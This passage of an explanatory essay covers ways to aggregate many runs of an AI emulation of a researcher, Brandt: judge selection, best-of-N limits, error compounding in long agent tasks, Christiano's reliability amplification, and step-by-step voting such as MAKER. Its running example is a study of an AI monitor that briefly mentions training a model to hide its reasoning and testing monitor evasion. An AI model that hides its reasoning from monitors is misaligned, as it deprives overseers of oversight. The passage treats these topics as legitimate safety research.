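A language model can read the runs and pick the one most like Brandt, but such judges have made basic mistakes. In *PersonaEval* (2025), models had to identify who was speaking in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. The best models were right about 69% of the time, while people were right 90.8% of the time. Newer models may do better. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) argues that one overall impression is a weak basis for judging a persona. Its method scores how the speaker frames the task, treats the other person and uses language, and it gave more accurate and stable judgements than an overall rating. For Brandt, a judge could first decide whether each run's verdict fits her published arguments, and only then consider the prose.

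Maryanskyy and colleagues compared selection by model judges with voting on 42 tasks, ranging from debugging to organ allocation policy. One team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another of three copies of Claude Opus. Either a panel of three other models picked the best answer, or the team members voted for it. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with ties counting as half a win.

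| Team and method | Same judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges select | 81% | 61% |
| Mixed team, members vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three copies, judges select | 51% | 50% |

Selection was worthwhile only for the mixed team. Voting among copies was not tested. The independent judges rated every comparison for the copies a tie, although one judge called nearly everything a tie. The team of copies had only three members, all run at one temperature. These results concern the quality of answers, not their likeness to a person, but the same difficulty applies to judging likeness. If all of Brandt's runs recommend a staged rollout in similar words, a judge has no basis for choosing one.

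In an unplanned comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the mixed team's result to 93%, or 73% with independent judges. A good judge can ignore a weak answer, whereas voting gives it the same weight as a strong one. The group could therefore include a model that emulates Brandt badly on most questions and well on a few, if the judge can recognise the good runs.

The fall from 81% to 61% shows why the judge that selects a run shouldn't also grade it. Beirami and colleagues prove that the selected run beats a fresh run at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time by the scorer's own measure, or 94% for sixteen runs. When ties are rare, selection comes close to that limit whatever the scorer measures. If the scorer counted commas, for example, the selected run would have more commas than a fresh run about 94% of the time. A 94% win rate by the scorer's own measure is therefore no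 evidence that the selected run is any closer to Brandt.

Correctness tests avoid much of this trouble because a program either passes or fails. They suit a group that wants the right answer. In the example of the four checks, a perfect test would have selected the logging check, even though Brandt never considered it.

### When more runs make the pick worse

Selection uses only the order of the scores, and mostly the top of that order. With sixteen runs, half of all picks come from the top 4% of what the emulation would produce, and with 64 runs from about the top 1%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard formula for the average quality of the pick:

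$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Here $u$ is an output's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at that rank. For Brandt, true quality would be the chance of matching her. Gui and colleagues prove that adding runs can lower the quality of the pick only if $Q$ falls somewhere as the score rises. With a likeness score, $Q$ could easily fall near the top, if fairly Brandt-like runs are good and the highest-scoring ones are pastiche.

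The effect of adding runs also depends on the kind of error in the score. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, more runs keep improving the pick. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually reflect only error, and the pick becomes no better than a random run. If errors are largest for bad answers, the pick can become worse than a random run.

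Adding more runs has diminishing returns, even with a perfect scorer. When quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 runs is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations for any method of selecting from $N$ runs. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the gain from 16 runs falls to about half a standard deviation.

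Gui and colleagues found that harmful selection was rare in existing collections of model answers to mathematics, science, coding and other questions with checkable answers, and that all the cases were in coding. In a separate experiment, one scorer received mathematics answers without the questions. Accuracy was highest with four candidates and about six points lower with 256. The drop nearly disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the layout of the text seems to have caused it. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on scores for how closely a run resembles a particular person.

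The group can use Brandt's test questions to look for a downturn. It makes sixteen runs per question and works out how often the picked run would match her if it were chosen from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. It uses half of the questions to choose the best number of runs, then checks that choice on the other half, as Gui and colleagues did with their own limits on the number of candidates.

### Choosing between them

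Voting works well when a question has a short list of possible answers and most runs match Brandt, and it needs no scorer. Picking one run works well for long answers whose parts depend on one another and for questions where she probably disagrees with the default, but only if the scorer's picks have already matched her better than random runs on distinctive test questions. Without such a test, a single fresh run is a safer guide to her unusual opinions than either method.

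The group can also combine voting and picking. It can vote on the verdict, then let a colleague choose the best-argued run among those that reached it. This produces a coherent text but keeps any mistake in the vote. Alternatively, colleagues can first discard the runs that Brandt would never have written, and the group can then count the verdicts of the rest. The Dennett experts did fairly well at this kind of sorting.

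If Brandt has ten minutes to spare, she could read three short runs with different verdicts and mark the one closest to her own view, which takes less time than writing an answer. Her choice would make the result more reliable, but the group couldn't count that result as a success for the emulation.

If the group only wants ideas, it hardly matters how closely a run resembles the researcher. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that experts could generate many outputs from a model of a philosopher and pick the most interesting as starting points.

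A reader who receives only the selected run sees one confident text and can't tell whether the other fifteen runs agreed with it. The group should therefore attach the number of runs, the scorer it used, and how many runs reached the same verdict.

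## Voting at every step of a long piece of research

The votes and selections described so far all work on finished answers. If the company asks Brandt's emulation to study the monitor, each run must choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, read the results and decide what to do next. Sixteen runs would deliver sixteen finished studies, and a vote among them may come too late to correct drift that affected the earlier steps.

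### Mistakes made early

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in which AI agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. After its first mistake, an agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Difficult tasks may account for part of that ratio, because agents make more mistakes throughout them. Errors of reasoning and planning ruined runs most often.

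A run that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step project without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts. If sixteen runs each finished a study, all sixteen studies would almost certainly contain a mistake, leaving no correct study for a vote to select.

Choosing among finished runs still helps when some of them have succeeded. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to pick one run from several. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on the analysis of biological data. The best of six much larger models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs, so a group can't count on a model to find where a long study went wrong.

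The alternative is to divide the work into short steps, have several fresh runs do each one, and settle the result before the next step begins.

### Three copies that approve one another's proposals

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a version of this in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He wanted to build a capable system from many copies of a weaker one, and saw that combining them carelessly makes the whole less reliable. If ten copies each fail 1% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the combination fails nearly 10% of the time.

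In Christiano's scheme, each copy is bad with a small probability ε and otherwise good. Three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

The scheme fails if two or more of the three copies are bad, which happens with probability $3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$. Exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε. If the procedure then chose at random, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, which would bring the failure rate back to about ε. The improvement therefore depends entirely on good copies recognising each other's good proposals. If they always do, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.03%, which is on the order of ε². If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten, the rate falls only to about 0.3%.

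Voting sometimes can't reduce the failure rate. Christiano imagines a decision with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the good copies can't agree on an answer, the bad answer looks exactly like the others, and the failure rate stays at 1% however many copies take part.

Computer code has the same problem in a milder form, because many differently written programs can all be correct. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming exercises and by 0.5 points on a test of function calls. Approval voting works better than counting identical answers, because a run can approve a proposal it would not have written. Brandt could word an experimental protocol in many acceptable ways, so each run should judge whether she would accept the one proposed.

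A commenter objected that the scheme works only if the chance of failure is small on every input. If the copies usually fail on a particular question, voting makes failure on that question more likely. Christiano's definition does require a good copy to behave well on all inputs, and he leaves the remaining cases to a separate problem called security amplification.

For an emulated researcher, this objection applies to the most important cases, which are the distinctive questions on which most runs give the default answer. On these questions, approval voting works no better than an ordinary vote if the runs that favour the default answer also approve it.

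### A plan that outlasts the run

Voting is harder over a series of decisions, because each of Christiano's three copies may propose an action that makes sense only as part of a larger plan. Choosing one action commits the group to the copy that proposed it, since the other two don't know how to continue the plan and can't take over if that copy later fails.

Even when runs vote unanimously for a step, they can disagree about what should follow it. Three of Brandt's runs might all propose collecting 500 transcripts from the monitor, one to train a model that hides its reasoning, another to have staff label them for false alarms, and the third to compare families of models. Fresh starts make this worse because, by the next step, even the run that had the winning plan is gone, and only what it wrote down remains.

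Christiano answers that the copies must be able to develop a joint version of whatever one copy would have kept in mind. For Brandt's emulation, that means a written plan with the purpose of the study, the next few steps, the reasons for them, and the results that would make her abandon it. The runs vote on the plan, and every later run receives it.

Giving each run the plan conflicts with the earlier advice to keep old verdicts out of handover summaries, because a plan is a verdict about what to do. If the plan is wrong, every later run inherits the mistake. The group can limit the damage by giving a few fresh runs the results of each stage, but not the plan, and asking what Brandt would do next. If their answers differ from the plan, the other runs may be following it only because each one reads it.

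Discussion also has drawbacks. Christiano notes that copies that spend time criticising proposals have less time to think about the decision, and that one copy much more capable than the rest could sway them even when it is wrong. Runs that talk to each other are also no longer independent. A group can avoid some of these problems by collecting proposals from three runs that don't communicate and having other fresh runs judge the proposals without being told which ones came from the same run.

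### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting at each step much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. In earlier tests, single models had failed beyond five or six disks.

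For each move, MAKER calls a model with the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then uses the new position in the call for the next move. The experiment used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with $k = 3$.

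The effect of requiring a lead is easy to calculate if each run is right with probability $p$ and all wrong runs give the same answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer finishes $k$ ahead. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer finishes $k$ ahead. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as its reverse. That holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

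$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, a step comes out right with probability 0.9986. The chance of no errors over 100 steps is then about 0.87, compared with 0.00003 for single runs. With $p = 0.4$, the probability per step is only 0.23, so voting is less accurate than a single run. Ordinary majority voting also reduces accuracy when $p$ is below one half.

Running until one answer leads by a set number of votes is more efficient than fixing the number of runs. At $p = 0.9$, a lead of three takes 3.7 runs on average and is right more often than a majority of five, which is right on 99.1% of steps. Most steps finish after three votes, and the extra runs go to steps where the answers disagree.

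The procedure forbids sampling until the tally looks right, but it allows sampling until one answer leads by $k$ votes because that rule treats all answers alike. The group fixes $k$ before sampling and may not change it after seeing which answer is ahead.

MAKER also discards suspicious responses instead of repairing them. It rejects any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, versus about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding responses helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

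A group could likewise discard any run of Brandt's emulation that omits a verdict or refers to her in the third person. Length is a riskier test, because the runs that report something odd about the monitor may also be the longest. Before using such a rule, the group should check on its test questions that the rule doesn't remove distinctive answers more often than others.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move. The two responses recorded the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and its lead grew with additional samples. But even in a puzzle with uniform steps, the runs could share a misreading of a step.

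### What each step costs

When the right answer wins with probability $P$, the average number of runs per step is

$$\frac{k(2P-1)}{2p-1}$$

which is close to $k/(2p-1)$ when $P$ is near 1. The table shows how many runs a group needs for a 95% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

| Chance that one run is right | Lead required | Average runs per step | Runs for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
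| 95% | 3 | 3.3 | 333 |
| 90% | 4 | 5.0 | 500 |
| 80% | 6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 9 | 22 | 2,250 |
| 60% | 19 | 95 | 9,500 |

Making each run more accurate therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If better evidence in the brief raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, it would cut that number by about nine-tenths. The length of the project matters less, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 90% accuracy, the required lead rises from four to eight when the project grows from 100 steps to a million.

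Voting less often takes more work. If each run does ten steps in a row and the group votes on the whole sequence, few sequences match exactly. At 90% accuracy, the group then needs 965 steps' worth of work to reach the same 95% target, nearly twice as much as when it votes at every step. With a single vote at the end, it needs about 8 million. These figures follow from Meyerson's formulas and count only sequences that match the right one or the most common wrong one. They leave out the reading each run has to do. A position in Towers of Hanoi fits on three lines, but each fresh run of Brandt's emulation may need to read the full brief and hours of logs.

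Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a cost of $22 per agent-hour for nine automated researchers that worked on a problem in AI training. If each of 100 steps took an hour at that price, one run per step would cost $2,200 in total, and voting at 90% accuracy would cost about $11,000.

The group could instead spend the money on one run that thinks longer about each step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options by the errors that would remain with an unlimited budget, since voting can't correct errors that most runs share, and a single run makes some errors however long it thinks. In the paper's illustration, a run fails on 5.5% of bookkeeping entries and the correlation between runs is 0.12. If the shared failures have one common cause, voting can't reduce the error rate below 0.7%. Voting is then the better use of a large budget if longer thinking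 would leave more than 0.7% of entries wrong. Even with an error rate of 0.7% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is only about 50%.

### Steps that most runs get wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same kind of voting on a puzzle with less uniform steps. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces must swap places on a one-dimensional board. The prompt again supplied the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini made each move in a separate call, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes.

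| Method with o4-mini | Solved, $n=11$ | Solved, $n=12$ | Tokens per attempt, $n=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| Voting on each move | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| Voting with lookahead | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

Going from 11 to 12 pieces a side adds only 25 moves, from 143 to 168, yet success with voting dropped from 76% to 16%. Most moves still had almost no errors, but on a few, more than half of the calls were wrong, often because the model miscounted a long row of identical pieces. More votes can't correct those moves, and a single wrong move ruins the attempt because later calls receive only the position it produced.

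Lookahead recovered many of these cases. When the first votes on a move disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves, starting either from the current position or from the one before. Pushkin and Abbé counted the answers these sequences gave for the disputed move. On the hardest move for GPT-5.2 with 15 pieces a side, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that move and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The starting point can therefore matter more than the number of votes.

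This method depends on disagreement among votes to find the hard moves. With 17 pieces a side, 17 calls to GPT-5.2 often all chose the same wrong move, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that a mixed team would catch some errors that copies of one model miss.

Research has hard steps too, but lookahead may not expose them. A miscounted row of pieces eventually produces an impossible position. But if Brandt's emulation chooses the false-alarm audit when she would choose the evasion test, the next eight steps of a sensible audit contain no contradiction, so nothing prompts the run to go back.

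### Which steps to vote on

Towers of Hanoi has exactly one right move at each step, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They distinguish execution, which MAKER tested, from insight, which includes finding ideas and plans. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to break multiplication problems into smaller ones, and with enough votes they solved every five-digit problem. But unlike a research direction, a multiplication problem has a correct result however an agent divides it. Brandt's choice of direction may also be the minority answer in the cases where it matters most.

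Consider a study of the monitor with 20 steps. On 18 of them, such as checking a calculation, a run does what Brandt would do 95% of the time. Steps 1 and 11 are decisions about direction with two options each, and there a run matches her only 40% of the time. The votes require a lead of three. (The numbers are again invented, and the errors are independent.)

| How the group settles the steps | Chance of following Brandt throughout | Average number of runs |
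|---|---|---|
| One fresh run per step | 6% | 20 |
| Vote on all 20 steps | 5% | 76 |
| Vote on the 18 routine steps, one fresh run for each decision | 16% | 62 |
| Vote on the 18 routine steps, Brandt makes both decisions | 99.7% | 60 |
| Vote on the 18 routine steps, pursue both options at each decision | 99.7% that one of four branches does | 180 |

Voting at every step takes nearly four times as many runs as not voting, and the result is slightly less likely to match what Brandt would have done. The routine work becomes almost perfect, but it is usually part of a study she would not have chosen. Getting two answers from Brandt herself would help more than adding any number of runs.

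Voting suits steps with a definite answer that most runs can find, such as whether a calculation is right, whether a transcript mentions the monitor, or whether the code follows the protocol. Any of these checks that a program can do should be left to the program, and voting can be used for the rest.

When the parts of a step depend on one another, as in an experimental design or a written argument, it is better to let one run complete the whole step and have other fresh runs look for faults. The faults they find are often factual, so the group can vote on them.

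Some evidence suggests that the steps shouldn't be too small either. When Anthropic's researchers made their agents follow a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning and writing code, the agents made much less progress. Without the fixed sequence, the agents ran small tests of an idea before committing to larger ones. The agents were scored on an objective measure of success, and nobody measured their likeness to a person, but the same could apply to a researcher whose skill lies partly in deciding when to change course. A stage for Brandt's emulation could therefore be one complete experiment, provided it ends before the point at which the group's tests show drift.

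Decisions about direction include what to study, what evidence would be convincing and when to stop. The group should mark these in advance, because a vote can be unanimous even when the step isn't routine. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Such an intervention is a natural time to put a decision about direction to Brandt.

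If she isn't available, the group can keep several branches open. Anthropic gave each of its nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. To get real alternatives from Brandt's emulation, the group may likewise have to assign the evasion test to some runs and the audit to others, because nearly all fresh runs could otherwise choose the audit.

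Two options at each of five decisions make 32 branches, so the group has to close some along the way. If a small pilot study shows that an experiment is impractical, that is a good reason to drop it, whoever proposed it. When several branches remain workable, the group can show Brandt a one-page summary of each when she next has time, or deliver more than one study and state where they diverged. A vote among the runs would bring back the default that the branches were meant to avoid.
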